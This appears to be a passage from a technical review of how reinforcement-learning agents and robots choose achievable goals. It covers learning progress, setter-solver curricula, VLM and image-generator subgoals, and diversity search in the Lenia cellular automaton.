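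The planner needed training pairs that were far apart in time. In one run, it succeeded in 97.5% of trials when trained on pairs from whole trajectories, but in 35.0% when the pairs were at most 50 steps apart. The agent did not have to discover the doorway, because the 9,807 recorded trajectories covered both rooms and the passage between them.

However, elapsed time is not evidence of control. If a cloud drifts steadily across the window, a network could learn to predict the time between two images from the cloud's position alone, without using any information about the kettle.

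Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, instead use d*(s, g), which in a predictable world is the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g. They describe each goal by its distance from every state:

$$\varphi(g) = [\,d^*(s_1,g),\; d^*(s_2,g),\; \ldots,\; d^*(s_K,g)\,]$$

A goal can be described by the number of steps it takes to reach it from each position. In a corridor with three positions, a goal at the far end has the description (2, 1, 0), whatever a television on the wall is showing. Park and colleagues prove that two images of the same underlying situation get the same description, and that the description contains enough information for an optimal policy.

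But the proof counts a goal as reached when the underlying situation matches, and an agent that sees only images can't check this. It also assumes that the noise in each image depends only on the current situation. That fits a screen with random flicker better than a cloud whose position depends on where it was a moment ago.

In practice, a network learns an approximate description from recorded data and passes it to the policy. This improved goal reaching across 20 tasks, some with coordinates and some with images.

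### Practising where results are changing

Even with a better measure of success, the agent still has to decide which goals deserve more attempts. One way is to track learning progress within groups of goals, as SAGG-RIAC does in hand-made goal spaces, and favor the groups where results are changing. Results stay steady both for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it cannot influence. With images, the agent needs another way to group its goals.

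*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018) grouped goals by latent variables. A simulated arm with seven joints sees two balls in 64-by-64-pixel images. It can grasp and move one ball, while the other moves at random. Before the arm moves, a VAE trains on generated images of both balls in all possible positions.

Laversanne-Finot and colleagues compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE, which penalizes codes more heavily for departing from the prior. The heavier penalty encourages a disentangled code, in which each latent variable responds to one property of the scene, such as the horizontal position of one ball. They split the latent variables into small groups called modules. To set a goal, the agent picks a module and draws target values only for the variables in it, so a goal can involve one ball without the other.

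After an attempt at goal τ, the agent measures its progress as

$$\delta = C(\tau, o') - C(\tau, o)$$

where C is the distance to the goal in the module's variables, o is the new outcome, and o′ is the outcome of the earlier attempt whose goal was closest to τ. If the earlier attempt left the ball 4 cm from τ and the new one leaves it 1 cm away, progress is 3 cm. For the wandering ball, the new outcome is as likely to be further away as closer, so progress averages out to about zero.

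Each module's interest, Υ_i, is a running average of its progress. A thousand updates without progress reduce it to 37% of its earlier value. The agent picks module i out of N with probability

$$p(i) = 0.9\,\frac{\Upsilon_i}{\sum_k \Upsilon_k} + \frac{0.1}{N}$$

The researchers ran each method 20 times, with 10,000 attempts per run, and measured exploration by counting how many of 900 cells the movable ball visited. The arm could reach about 80% of those cells. With the disentangled code, the agent that used modules explored as well as one that received the true positions of the balls, and much better than one that drew goals for all latent variables at once. Interest was high only for the module that encoded the movable ball, so the agent had also learned which part of the image it controlled.

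With the ordinary VAE's entangled code, modules did more harm than good. Each module contained only part of the information about the movable ball, mixed with information about the other ball. The modules' interest values then fluctuated at random, and the agent repeated movements that had not affected the movable ball.

Laversanne-Finot and colleagues used the same trained representation of each kind in all 20 runs, so the runs varied the exploration but not the representations. The experiment therefore shows the value of a disentangled representation once an agent has one, but not how reliably an agent would get one. The β-VAE also benefited from pictures in which the two balls moved independently and covered every position evenly.

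### Grouping whole images

Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, avoided the need for a disentangled code by grouping whole images. Their method works on top of an existing algorithm that seeks novelty:

1. A network that others trained to detect objects in photographs converts every stored image into features, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images by these features.
2. For each cluster, the agent measures progress as SAGG-RIAC does, by comparing the older and newer halves of its recent scores.
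3. It picks a cluster, with a preference for those where scores have changed most.
4. The underlying algorithm picks a novel image from that cluster as the goal.

The agent also returns to goals that it is forgetting, because falling scores count too. The reward is a distance in the latent space of a VAE that keeps training, so the agent rescores its old attempts every round. Otherwise, a change in the VAE could look like a change in skill.

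The test environment had three rooms with 14 objects, which the agent saw in first person. The agent started in a room with a television that it could switch on. The screen then showed a photograph picked at random from a set of 50,000, with a 10% chance of changing at every step. The agent could control whether the television was on, but not what it showed.

Kovač and colleagues tested the agents on 20 goal images of the other objects. The score measures how closely the objects in the final view match those in the goal image, and 1 is a perfect match. The table gives averages over 15 runs. The "Count-based" method favours images whose shrunken versions the agent has rarely seen.

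| Underlying method | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | Goals showing the television on, alone | The same, with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.147 | 0.477 | 80% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 0.332 | 0.516 | 45% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 0.369 | 0.537 | 23% | 15% |

Without GRIMGEP, performance also declined over time as the agents kept practising on the television. With it, they did not forget in this way.

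The count-based agent still chose few television goals when Kovač and colleagues picked clusters at random, so learning progress was not what kept it away from the television. It probably chose few because the thousands of different pictures on the screen fill only a few clusters. But with random picks, the agent mostly chose goals that showed the clock in front of its starting position, because many clusters consisted of such images. Learning progress moved it on to the other rooms.

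The object detector had learned from outside data, which limits the method to scenes with realistic objects. An agent that had to learn its own features could form clusters that mix the television with things it can control.

### Generating goals of a chosen difficulty

Learning progress needs repeated attempts at similar goals. Some methods instead estimate directly whether the agent can achieve a goal. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, distinguish three things that such a method has to consider:

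- A goal is valid if some policy has a chance above zero of achieving it.
- Its feasibility is the probability that the current policy will achieve it.
- Coverage is the variety of the goals that the agent sets, measured by their entropy.

A network called the setter, S, takes a random vector z and a requested success rate f, and produces a goal. Another network, the judge, estimates the log-odds J(g) that the agent will achieve goal g. The setter trains to minimise the sum of three losses, one for each property:

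$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(S^{-1}(g,f))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(J(S(z,f)) - \sigma^{-1}(f))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(S(z,f))\big]$$

The first term makes the setter more likely to generate goals that the agent has achieved, whether or not it was trying to. Training adds a little noise to these goals. The second term penalises goals that the judge rates as easier or harder than requested. In this term, σ⁻¹(f) = log(f/(1−f)) converts the requested success rate f to log-odds, which are 0 for 50% and −2.2 for 10%. The third term spreads the goals out.

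In the main experiments, the agent saw images of a furnished 3D room and could pick up objects. Its goals were colours rather than images. It had to make the average colour at the centre of its view match a target, or match two colours side by side. To see green, for example, it might carry a yellow object to a blue one and look between them.

Some combinations of two losses were enough for single colours, but for pairs, removing any of the three made the agent substantially worse. Goal GAN, the earlier method that generates goals of medium difficulty, did equally well at finding locations but worse with colours, because it tended to choose goals that were too easy. Each version had only three runs.

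When the room's colours changed every episode, the setter did better if it received an observation of the current room, much as CC-RIG benefits from the first image of an attempt. In a grid world where the agent combines objects to make new ones, training on this setter's goals worked almost as well as training on goals drawn from the true set of possible tasks. With more objects and colours, the setter could no longer reliably generate feasible goals.

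A goal can be valid in this sense even if the agent can't control whether it reaches it. A particular photograph on Kovač and colleagues' television is valid, because switching the television on produces it one time in 50,000. The success rates requested of the setter are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if it meets them accurately, only about 1% of the goals it proposes have a success rate below 1%.

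### Trying to avoid the goal

An agent can test whether it controls an outcome by comparing what happens when it seeks that outcome with what happens when it avoids it. In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues (2023) start with a long list of yes-or-no features that a designer supplies, which they call proto-goals, such as "the taxi is in this square". Their agent discards any it has never observed and any it appears unable to reach from any stored situation.

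For each feature g, the agent also estimates two values. V_seek is the discounted chance of encountering g while trying to, and −V_avoid is the same chance while trying not to. The agent treats g as uncontrollable if, on average over stored situations,

$$\mathbb{E}_s[V_{seek}(s,g)] - \mathbb{E}_s[-V_{avoid}(s,g)] < \tau_2$$

where τ₂ is a small threshold. If a robot sees sunshine half the time whichever it tries to do, the difference is zero and sunshine drops out. If it gets the kettle onto the stove 80% of the time when it tries to, and 5% when it tries not to, the difference is 0.75.

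In small test worlds, the comparison correctly filtered out a timer, randomly flashing pixels and a taxi passenger's destination, none of which the agent could control. In the taxi world, the remaining goals at first concerned the taxi's position and later also the passenger's.

The agent also solved harder tasks. In puzzles based on the game NetHack, where the features were words in the game's messages, the agent beat a standard agent at building a bridge out of boulders. In a simplified level of the puzzle game Baba Is You, it learned to reach the goal within 200 million frames, while Agent57, a strong agent that seeks novelty, made no progress.

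This test would not work on whole images. A robot can hardly ever reproduce a picture with a particular cloud in it, whether it is trying to reach that picture or avoid it, so both chances are close to zero. The robot would therefore discard the whole goal, including the kettle. It first needs to split the picture into parts, as a disentangled code does, and then test each part separately.

### Choosing goals by estimated difficulty

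*DISCOVER* chooses among states that the agent has already reached, and adds the question of whether a goal leads towards a final target g*. It trains several value networks to estimate the number of steps from one state to another as a negative value. V is their average and σ their disagreement. From the starting state s₀, the agent picks the past state g that maximises

$$\alpha\,[V(s_0,g) + \beta\sigma(s_0,g)] + (1-\alpha)\,[V(g,g^*) + \beta\sigma(g,g^*)]$$

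V(s₀, g) is high for goals that the agent can reach quickly, and σ(s₀, g) is high for goals that are still uncertain. The second bracket favours goals that seem close to the target, or whose distance from it is uncertain. The method adjusts α to keep the success rate near 50%. If the agent misses too many goals, α should rise, which gives more weight to goals within reach. (The published update rule has the wrong sign and would lower α instead.)

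The target helped a lot in big spaces. In mazes with two to six dimensions, *DISCOVER* reached a 10% success rate within 50 million steps every time, while methods without a target failed in more than three dimensions. All goals in these tests were positions or other coordinates, not images. An agent without a final target also could not use the second bracket.

Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, questions how such methods measure difficulty. Most use the agent's success rate on its immediate attempts. His method, ULEE, gives the agent a series of H episodes with the same goal and counts only the last K:

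$$d(g) = 1 - \text{average success over the last } K \text{ episodes}$$

ULEE gives a goal a difficulty of 0 and counts it as learnable if the agent succeeds in all of the last K episodes, even if it failed at first. It trains a network to predict this difficulty for new goals and normally picks goals with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Another policy searches each environment for difficult candidate goals.

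Pappalardo tested ULEE in symbolic grid worlds without images. A typical goal was to change the objects in the grid until there was a certain number of each. After this training, the agent received new tasks without being told the goal, and within 20 episodes it achieved more than twice as many goals as an agent acting at random. Measuring difficulty after practice helped more as the tasks got harder. But in two of the three sets of tasks, the agent earned no reward on 60% of the tasks even after 20 episodes.

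### Goals that are out of reach only for now

Like Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, these methods can mistake a goal the agent hasn't yet learned to reach for an impossible one. Suppose a robot that hasn't learned to grasp opens a drawer by luck once in 1,000 attempts. It has a 98% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, and if it does, the drawer looks the same as a locked one, with zero learning progress for both. Once the robot can grasp, it might quickly learn to open the unlocked drawer, but not if it has dropped that goal for good. The methods therefore have to keep updating their estimates.

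| Method | What the goals are | How the estimates change |
|---|---|---|
| Laversanne-Finot and colleagues | Latent variables of images | The agent picks a random module in 10% of attempts |
| Kovač and colleagues | Past images | The agent recomputes progress from recent rounds |
| Racanière and colleagues | Colours, locations or grid objects | The judge keeps training, and the setter also requests very low success rates |
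| Bagaria and colleagues | Yes-or-no features | The agent re-estimates control and reach several times a minute |
| *DISCOVER* | Past coordinates | The value networks keep training, and uncertain goals get a bonus |
| Pappalardo | Object counts or grid layouts | The predictor trains only on recent goals |

As the number of groups grows, random checks need more attempts to cover them all. With five modules, making 10% of attempts random gives each module at least one attempt in 50 on average. With 1,000 clusters, that minimum falls to one in 10,000, and the robot with the drawer could wait a long time for its next try.

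Bagaria and colleagues' agent can reconsider a goal without attempting it, because it estimates both chances from stored experience, including experience gathered while pursuing other goals. If the robot opens the drawer while reaching for a cup, the estimate for the open drawer can rise. But the drawer must still open by accident, and someone must have put "the drawer is open" on the list of features.

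## Can models trained on other data show an agent what is achievable?

An image model trained on large amounts of internet images and video can generate a picture of an open drawer for a robot that has never opened one. The model already produces realistic scenes, so the robot doesn't have to start from visual noise or wait until it has collected enough images to train its own VAE.

Internet data show what tends to happen in the world, but not whether this drawer is locked or whether this robot's arm can reach it. Some methods avoid this problem by using only images that a robot has produced, which makes the goals achievable by construction. Others filter the proposed images or let the robot try to reach them.

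### Ranking images the agent has already reached

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text together. The agent receives a task in words, such as opening a green drawer. At regular intervals, the algorithm takes five images from the agent's latest attempt and uses the VLM to judge whether each is closer to the finished task than the best image so far. It adds the images judged closer to a list of at most ten candidate goals. The agent then practises reaching the top candidate, with a reward based on the distance between VAE codes. For example, the goal can change from an image of the hand at the handle to one of the drawer slightly open, and later to one of the drawer wide open.

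The VLM sometimes picks the wrong image, so the algorithm also compares pairs of candidates repeatedly and rates them with the Elo system from chess. An image with rating e_i has an expected score against one with rating e_j of

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(e_j-e_i)/400}}$$

After each comparison, its rating changes by 32(S_i − E_i), where S_i is the actual score. In chess, that is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. (The published formula lists −1 for a win and 1 for a loss, which would push the ratings the wrong way.)

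Suppose two images have equal ratings and the VLM wrongly ranks the worse one higher. With chess scoring, the better image loses 16 points, but it gains 17.5 the next time the VLM ranks the pair correctly. If the VLM is correct 70% of the time, the better image will settle about 147 points ahead on average.

The agent succeeded in about 95% of trials on average across two classic control tasks and five simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. The best competing method, which trains a reward network on the VLM's comparisons, reached about 45%. Both methods queried the VLM the same number of times, and Zakharov and Whiteson think the other method needs more queries. Their agent learned the robot tasks with about 4,500 queries.

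Every goal here comes from the agent's own camera, so it is guaranteed to be achievable. For the same reason, the VLM can't suggest an open drawer until the agent has at least moved one. The method also discards most of what the agent discovers, so it produces one well-chosen goal rather than a record of everything the agent can achieve. If the agent happens to open a window while practising with the drawer, that image won't stay on the list, because it doesn't help with the task.

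### Drawing the next goal image

An image generator can propose outcomes that the robot has never produced. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced SuSIE (Subgoal Synthesis via Image Editing). Black, Nakamoto and colleagues started with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, and trained it further on about 45,000 labelled robot recordings and 75,000 video clips of people handling objects. Given a frame and an instruction, the model learned to produce a frame from slightly later in the same recording.

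A separate goal-conditioned policy learns from robot data to reach goal images a short time ahead. When the robot gets an instruction, the generator creates an image of the next subgoal, the policy tries to reach it for a fixed number of steps, and the generator then creates another based on the new camera image.

The table shows success rates on a real robot arm. Setting A resembled the robot data, B had a new background and a bell pepper that was hard to grip, and C had a table surface unlike any in the robot data. RT-2-X is a model with 55 billion parameters that outputs actions directly. The last column gives results for a policy that received a real photograph of the finished task.

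| Setting | SuSIE | RT-2-X | Policy with a photograph of the finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 43% | 83% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| C | 88% | 75% | 78% |

The robot did better with generated images than with the photographs, especially in setting B, even though the photographs were certainly achievable. A nearby subgoal shows the gripper in position, which the policy would have to work out for itself if given only a distant goal. An achievable goal is therefore not much use if it is too far away for the current policy to reach.

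The outside data also helped. A generator with the same design but no internet training produced consistently poor images. Without the clips of people, success fell from 50% to 30% in setting B and from 88% to 80% in setting C.

SuSIE's only test of whether a subgoal is achievable is to try to reach it. Black and colleagues point out that training the generator separately from the policy assumes that the policy can reach anything the recordings show. To limit the harm when this assumption fails, SuSIE trains the generator to produce subgoals only a short way ahead and soon replaces a bad subgoal with a new one.

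### Subgoals that look right but mislead the robot

*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) reports that image and video generators sometimes produce "photorealistic yet physically infeasible frames that confuse low-level policies". Generators also produce images that don't fit the task. In one trial, a robot had to put a red bell pepper in a bowl. Partway through, the image generator SuSIE produced a subgoal that didn't match the instruction, and the robot hesitated and dropped the pepper.

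To address this, they draw four to eight candidate subgoals and use a classifier to choose one. The classifier takes the current image, a candidate and the instruction, and estimates the probability that moving from the current image to the candidate makes progress on the task. It is trained on real pairs of images from successful recordings and on three kinds of negative example: pairs with the wrong instruction, pairs with an unrelated goal image, and pairs in reverse order.

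This filter tests whether an image shows progress more than whether the robot can achieve it. A robot that has just opened a drawer can usually close it again, but the reversed pair counts as a bad example. Conversely, a picture of the pepper in the bowl would probably score well even if the bowl were beyond the robot's reach.

Hatch and colleagues also changed how they trained both the policy and the classifier. Programmers often crop and recolour training images at random to make a network more robust, normally altering the current image and the goal image in the same way. Hatch and colleagues altered the two differently, so the networks learned to cope with a goal image whose colours or framing don't quite match the camera's.

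They tested both changes on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark where a robot gets a chain of five instructions. The table gives the average number of instructions the robot completed in a row. UniPi generates a short video and infers the actions between its frames.

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| With the filter | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| With separately altered images | 3.51 | 1.10 |
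| With both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

For SuSIE, the filter alone made almost no difference. Many of its subgoals were probably achievable in every way that mattered, but had wrong colours or shapes that the policy couldn't handle. Once the policy could handle these errors, the filter helped a little more. On a real robot, using the filter with the improved policy raised SuSIE's success rate from 54% to 70% over 120 trials.

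The filter also makes mistakes. Given the instruction to put a banana in a drawer, it favored pictures of the banana going into a bowl, perhaps because the training data contain so many bowls. Hatch and colleagues suggest a filter based on what the policy can reach, but leave it to future work.

### Newer generators that account for reach

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, move the check to before the generator's training. Their system, DreamCan, learns from robot videos without action labels. A network estimates how quickly and reliably a robot gets from one image to another:

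$$R(s_i,s_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big]$$

Here τ is the number of steps until the robot first reaches s_j, and γ is 0.95. If the robot always arrives after 10 steps, the score is 0.60. The score is 0.30 if the robot arrives after 10 steps half the time and never arrives the other half, and 0.08 if it always takes 50 steps.

A search through each video then picks a sequence that ends close to the finished task and whose frames are easy to reach from one another. An extra term in the search keeps the frames reasonably spaced. A pretrained video generator, trained further on these sequences, produces similar ones for new scenes. The robot reached these subgoals more reliably than evenly spaced ones. With a small policy of 0.1 billion parameters, the system succeeded in 91.2% of trials on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of long tasks.

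The score is based on what robots did in the videos. Gao and colleagues assume that the policy's abilities broadly match that behaviour. If the policy is weaker or controls a shorter arm, it could get subgoals that it can't reach.

*PILOT* (2026) instead checks subgoals during use. A video generator proposes evenly spaced subgoals, and a separate world model predicts whether the robot's possible actions would lead towards them. The proposed subgoals can still be "unreachable or poorly timed", and the world model can only find the best available action for a bad subgoal. Generated subgoals have also spread to general-purpose robot models. *π0.7* (2026) follows SuSIE's approach with a 14-billion-parameter image model. It uses subgoal images because an instruction like "open the fridge door" doesn't show how to grasp the handle.

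### Robots that practise on generated goals

In most of these tests, a person supplied the instruction. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, came closer to goal discovery by having robots choose their own practice tasks in unfamiliar scenes. Their system, SOAR, works as follows:

1. A VLM looks at the scene and judges which tasks are possible. For example, it suggests opening a drawer only if the drawer is closed.
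2. The system picks the possible task that it has tried least.
3. SuSIE draws five subgoals in turn, and the policy pursues each for 20 steps.
4. The VLM judges from the last image whether the robot succeeded.
5. The policy trains on the successful attempts with hindsight relabelling.

The first step needed human help. The VLM proposed tasks beyond the robot's physical abilities, such as opening a microwave that was out of reach, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a list of tasks the robot could physically do, and the VLM only chose among them. They used CogVLM, which is now old. A current VLM may judge feasibility better, but a photograph doesn't show how hard a gripper can pull or whether a door is locked.

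Five robot arms practised in ten scenes for about 120 robot hours in total. Average success rose from 28% to 57% when each policy trained on data from its own scene. The robots needed no resets between attempts, because after a failure the VLM simply chose a task that suited the new state of the table. (Plexiglass barriers kept objects from falling off.)

The robots could therefore improve in unfamiliar scenes using goals a generator had drawn, but people had already worked out what the robots' bodies could do.

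### Using demonstrations as a path

A recording of the same robot doing a task contains only images that the robot can produce, at least from the same starting situation. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings as a source of goals. Its method, Cago, needs 10 to 20 demonstrations per task.

For every frame of a demonstration, Cago counts how often the agent has come close to it. It finds the latest frame with enough visits, such as 100, and draws a goal at random from the frames around it. If that frame is number 80 in a demonstration of 200 frames, a window of 10% of the demonstration on each side gives goals between frames 60 and 100. The agent pursues the goal, then hands control to an explorer trained to imitate the demonstrations. As the counts rise, the goals move towards the end of the task.

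In a simulated task called Disassemble, Cago succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 4% for PEG, which uses a world model to plan exploratory goals, and 2% for an agent that always pursued the last frame of a demonstration. On two other tasks, Cago reached 99% and 82%, compared with 76% and 54% for PEG. Part of Cago's lead came from its explorer and part from its choice of goals. Performance fell significantly when Duan and colleagues kept the explorer but always used the last frame as the goal.

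A version that used 64-by-64-pixel images did about as well as the one that used coordinates. But it counts visits by pixel distance, so it could record a frame as reached when the arm is in the right place and a small object is not.

The goals stop being achievable if the scene changes. In one task, the robot puts a peg into a hole in a box that it can't move. If the box has moved since the demonstration, every demonstration frame shows a situation the robot can't produce, however realistic it looks. The researchers therefore return the box to its original position before each practice attempt. The robot also learns only about outcomes near a path someone has already found.

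### Separating what is plausible from what an action can do

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, use video to decide which actions a robot should try in order to improve its world model. They start from Bayes' rule:

$$p(s'\,|\,s,a) \propto p(s'\,|\,s)\;p(a\,|\,s,s')$$

The first factor is how plausible it is for situation s′ to follow s, whatever the cause. A model can learn this from video without action labels, which is plentiful. The second factor is how likely it is that action a produced the change. Learning this requires recordings of the robot's own actions, which are scarce.

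The system's generator, trained on video, proposes several future situations. An inverse model infers an action that could lead to each, and the world model predicts what that action would do. The robot takes the action whose predicted outcome differs most from the proposed situation, and all the models except the generator train on what happens.

The inverse model is easier to learn than the world model because it can ignore everything the action doesn't affect. In small grid worlds, adding objects or floor tiles that changed colour at random made the world model much less accurate but hardly affected the inverse model. Across nine simulated tasks, the method needed about half as much data as the alternatives and improved the performance of policies trained with the world model by about 22%.

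The difference can be large even when the world model is right. Suppose the generator proposes an open drawer, the inverse model suggests pulling the handle, and the world model correctly predicts that the drawer will stay shut because it is locked. The difference will be large every time, so the robot may keep pulling. The grid-world tests largely avoided this problem because the generator trained on recordings of the same tasks, and Liu and colleagues chose new training data from existing recordings.

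### What is left for a robot in an unfamiliar room

Outside data remove most of the original search problem, because an image generator can draw an open cabinet before the robot has ever opened one. Many of the generated images are good goals. In SuSIE's setting C, which used an unfamiliar table, the robot usually attempted the right task, and nearly all the failures were bad grasps or dropped objects.

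None of these methods can determine from internet data alone which proposed goals fit the robot's body and the room, so they rely on recordings of the same robot, a list written by people, or attempts in the room. Robots also need goals that people rarely film or describe, such as nudging a box aside with the elbow. A generator trained on human activity may seldom propose these, so the robot would need to explore in other ways to find them.

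A filter based on the policy's current abilities could also reject goals that the robot would soon learn to reach. In one of SOAR's scenes, the robot took a green block out of its container in 20% of trials before practice and in 70% afterwards.

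## What happens when not even the experimenter knows which images are achievable?

In most tests so far, the experimenters knew which images were achievable and could score the agent against that set. For some systems, nobody knows the set, so it is hard to say how much of it a search has found.

An experimenter can know the rule of a cellular automaton without knowing which images it can produce. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which changes each cell according to the state of its neighbours. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either on or off, and the rule takes only a few lines to write down. Yet *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) points out that it took 40 years to find a moving pattern that copies itself.

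### Searching for patterns in Lenia

Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, applied goal exploration to Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. Their grid has 256 by 256 cells, each with an activity between 0 and 1. At every step, the program computes a weighted average u of the activity around each cell, then raises or lowers the cell's own activity in proportion to

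$$G(u) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

G is 1 when the average equals μ, falls to zero about 1.18σ to either side, and approaches −1 further away. A cell therefore fades if its surroundings are too empty or too crowded. Five other settings control the size and shape of the neighbourhood and the length of the time step.

In each experiment, the search chooses a starting pattern and rule settings, runs Lenia for 200 steps, and keeps the last image. The pattern and settings correspond to a robot's policy parameters, and the image is the outcome. In general, the only way to find out what a starting pattern turns into is to run it.

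Some runs end with a dead grid, and in others activity spreads across the whole grid as stripes or spirals. Reinke and colleagues were most interested in "animals", their name for compact patterns that hold together and look like microscopic creatures.

If the search picked the activity of all 65,536 cells at random, the starting pattern would look like static and would usually grow to fill the grid. The search therefore uses a small neural network to compute each cell's activity from its position, which produces smoother shapes. It varies a starting pattern by changing the network instead of the individual cells.

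### Training the goal space during the search

Péré and colleagues trained their VAE on images collected before the search. Doing the same for Lenia would require someone to have found a good range of patterns already. Reinke and colleagues instead train the VAE on the search's own results:

1. The search makes 1,000 runs with random starting patterns and rule settings, and stores the final images.
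2. For each later run, it draws a goal in the VAE's latent space. The goal has eight numbers, each drawn evenly from −3 to 3.
3. It finds the stored image whose code is closest to the goal, and makes random changes to the starting pattern and settings that produced it.
4. It runs Lenia and stores the new settings, image and code.
5. At regular intervals, it trains the VAE further, taking half of the training images from the most recent runs. It then recomputes the codes of all the stored images.

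The range in step 2 pushes the search outward, much as out-of-reach goals do for a robot arm. If the codes of stored images follow the VAE's standard bell curve, they typically lie about √8, or 2.8, from the centre. Goals drawn evenly from the range typically lie about √24, or 4.9, from the centre, so many fall outside the region of known patterns.

Reinke and colleagues compared this method with random search and with three other goal spaces. One consisted of five hand-made features, including total activity, asymmetry and how strongly the activity gathers around its centre. Another came from a VAE trained in advance on 558 patterns, half of them animals that a human expert had found. The third came from a VAE with random weights. They repeated each search of 5,000 runs ten times.

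Searches with hand-made or learned features found more diverse patterns than random search. Hand-made features produced as much variety as learned features among the patterns that fill the grid, but less among the animals. The VAE trained during the search did as well as the one trained on the expert's collection, so the collection was unnecessary.

In Lenia, an encoder with random weights did no better than random search. But in the TAXONS experiments, an untrained autoencoder was good enough for a maze, perhaps because a robot's position is easier to recover from an image than the shape of a Lenia pattern is.

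### Counting finds in 97 billion bins

These results depend on how Reinke and colleagues measured diversity. Péré and colleagues could divide a table into bins and work out which ones the ball could reach. Reinke and colleagues could not do this for Lenia, so they built a space in which to compare the searches. They pooled 42,500 patterns from all the methods, trained another VAE on them, and combined its eight latent variables with the five hand-made features. They then divided each of the 13 dimensions into seven sections and counted the bins that each search had filled.

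That makes 7¹³, or about 97 billion, bins. A search with 5,000 runs can fill at most one in 19 million of them, and nobody knows how many Lenia could fill. The number of filled bins therefore measures how much a search's results differ from one another, but not what share of the achievable set it has covered.

This measure can also count near-duplicates as separate finds. If two images differ by a tenth of a bin's width in each of the 13 dimensions, the chance that they fall into the same bin is 0.9¹³, or about 25%. This problem affects every method, and Reinke and colleagues found that changing the number of sections made little difference to their results.

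More seriously, the measure resembles the goal spaces it is used to compare. Eight of its 13 dimensions come from the same kind of network that guided the best searches, and the other five are the hand-made goal space itself. Reinke and colleagues think VAEs steer searches towards animals because they record a pattern's general form but blur its fine detail. If so, the VAE in the measure also misses differences between fine textures, and the measure would undercount what a search specialising in those textures found.

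A separate program, which didn't depend on this measure, classified a pattern as an animal if it was connected, did not wrap around the grid, and held at least 80% of all activity. By this test, the searches with learned features also found the highest proportion of animals. That supports the claim that VAEs steer the search towards animals, though it doesn't show how varied those animals were.

### How a search can look diverse by its own measure

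Suppose one search finds 100 blobs with different outlines, and another finds 100 striped patterns with different stripe widths. If diversity means the number of different outlines, the first search scores 100 and the second scores close to 1. If it means the number of different stripe widths, the scores are reversed.

Etcheverry and colleagues tested whether this happens in Lenia. They ran the same search with five goal spaces, each with eight dimensions:

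- the frequencies of textures in the image
- the shape of closed outlines
- statistics of the activity, such as those in the original work on Lenia
- the codes of a VAE trained on whole patterns
- the codes of a VAE trained on small patches

They then measured the results of every search in all five spaces. Each search did well in its own space but poorly in the others. The search based on texture frequencies was meant to find a variety of textures, but it found only vertical stripes of different widths, which counted as varied in its goal space.

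Any claim that one method is best is also doubtful, because the ranking depends on the space used to compare them. Etcheverry and colleagues conclude that a search should learn several goal spaces and look for variety in each, which they call meta-diversity.

### A tree of goal spaces

HOLMES (Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search) begins with a single small VAE. When the VAE's reconstruction error stops falling, the algorithm freezes it and sorts its stored patterns into two clusters. Each cluster gets a new VAE, which can reuse features from the old one but has its own latent space. The frozen VAE keeps sorting new patterns into the two branches. Either branch can later split, so the VAEs form a tree.

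Before each run, the search picks one of the VAEs at the leaves of the tree. It draws a goal from the smallest box that contains all the codes in that VAE's latent space, then varies the pattern closest to the goal. A VAE trained only on striped patterns can use all its latent variables to describe differences between stripes, whereas one trained on the whole collection would mostly record whether a pattern is striped.

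Etcheverry and colleagues stopped growing the tree after 11 splits, when it had 23 VAEs, and compared it with a search that used one larger VAE. Both searches trained their VAEs every 100 runs. The single VAE's features stopped changing after 200 runs. Since the first 1,000 runs were random, its goal space had settled before the search pursued any goals. Retraining a VAE during the search therefore doesn't guarantee that its features will adapt to what the search finds.

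The search with one VAE found a wide variety of compact patterns but little variety among those that fill the grid. HOLMES found more variety than random search in both categories. It also let a user steer the search by pausing after each split so the user could score each tip of the tree, then favouring the tips with high scores. The user gave an average of six scores at each of 11 pauses, which further increased variety in the preferred category. The user was a program that counted patterns of the preferred kind, so the test doesn't show how well HOLMES would work with a person whose preferences are vague or change.

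Etcheverry and colleagues chose a measure for this test by asking a human evaluator to judge diversity and checking which of the five spaces agreed best with those judgements. The space of outlines agreed best for compact patterns (98%), and the activity statistics agreed best for patterns that fill the grid (92%). This ties the score to a judgement made outside the algorithm, although a different evaluator might have favoured other spaces.

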